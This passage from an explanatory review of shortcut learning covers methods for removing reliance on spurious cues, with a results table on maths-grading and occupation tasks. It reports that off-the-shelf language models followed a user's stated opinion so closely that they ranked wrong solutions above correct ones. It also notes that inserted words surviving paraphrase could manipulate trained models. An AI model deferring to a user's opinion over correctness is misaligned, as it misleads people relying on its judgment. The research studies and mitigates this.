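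Matton and colleagues prove that suitable weights always exist under their assumptions. The right weight for each version is how often its value of the cue appeared with such a job description in training. They point out that these weights depend on the training distribution, so in general nobody can recover them from the model and unlabelled test data. In the biography example, if 99% of paralegals and 21.5% of attorneys in the training data had been women, the model would give the same 98% and 11% for a job description that makes "paralegal" 91% likely. Nobody could therefore tell from the two outputs whether the right answer is 70% or 91%. Unlabelled biographies don't help either if gender and occupation are unrelated in the test set.

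Fixed weights still rank texts correctly, because changing the cue shifts the model's log-odds by the same amount for every text. The plain average of 54% is therefore a poor probability estimate, but it can still be used to rank texts. Matton and colleagues also tried estimating the weights from the probability the model assigns to each edited text. This works if those probabilities reflect the training data and the edits are equally natural. Their final method checks for signs that these assumptions fail, and uses equal weights if there are any.

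They tested it on biographies and on judging whether solutions to maths problems were correct. The cue in the maths task was a sentence giving the user's opinion. In the test, they reversed the usual link between cue and answer, so that 95% of the correct solutions came with "I think this solution is incorrect". The table shows the average AUC of six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

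| Task and fine-tuning | Without edits | Averaged over edits | Model trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, whole text | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Maths, labels only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Maths, none | 0.113 | 0.609 | – |
| Occupation, whole text | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Occupation, labels only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Occupation, none | 0.762 | 0.792 | – |

The third row is strong evidence about ready-made models. Without any fine-tuning on the cue, they followed the user's opinion so closely that they usually ranked wrong solutions above correct ones. Changing only the opinion sentence brought them above chance. The remaining errors probably come from the difficulty of the maths, since training on balanced data didn't bring the AUC above 0.8 either.

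The occupation results may be somewhat optimistic, because Claude Opus edited the biographies for the method and the researchers also used such edits to create some of the training and test biographies. Texts where an edit changes the style as well as the gender would be a harder test. The method also requires a query for every value of the cue, which is easy with two genders but not with thousands of possible backgrounds.

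### When nobody knows the cue

Several methods try to infer an unknown cue from how a network learns. *Just Train Twice* treats the examples a briefly trained network gets wrong as those that contradict the cue. Li and colleagues found that with two cues, the result depends on when the first round of training stops. After one pass through the car pictures, the network's answers matched the background 83% of the time and the object 61%. After two passes, both figures were a little over 70%. Stopping after the first pass reduced the harm from misleading backgrounds but increased the harm from misleading objects, and stopping after the second did the reverse.

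No method can solve this problem from the data alone. A method will learn shape rather than location for the stars and moons only if it has a built-in bias toward shape, and that bias could be wrong for another task.

General cleaning of the data isn't reliable either. Mateos Salles had language models paraphrase texts that contained inserted words, hoping to remove the irrelevant ones. Enough survived to manipulate models trained on the paraphrases. Names and numbers can be especially hard to remove because they look like part of the content.

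Developers can use larger models, better-filtered data and the margin-control losses without knowing the cue. Each has reduced errors in some experiments, but none has reliably removed a shortcut. The largest improvements came when developers knew the cue, even if they could only describe it in words. Setlur and colleagues tested this on X-rays of collapsed lungs, where the cue is a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Training with GPT-4V's labels of the drains in 2,400 images raised worst-group accuracy from 51.8% to 68.6%, though the labels contain errors and also defined the groups in the test. When the cue is unknown, the most promising approach is therefore to search for candidates, use edits to check which ones affect the model's answers, and then apply a remedy designed for those.
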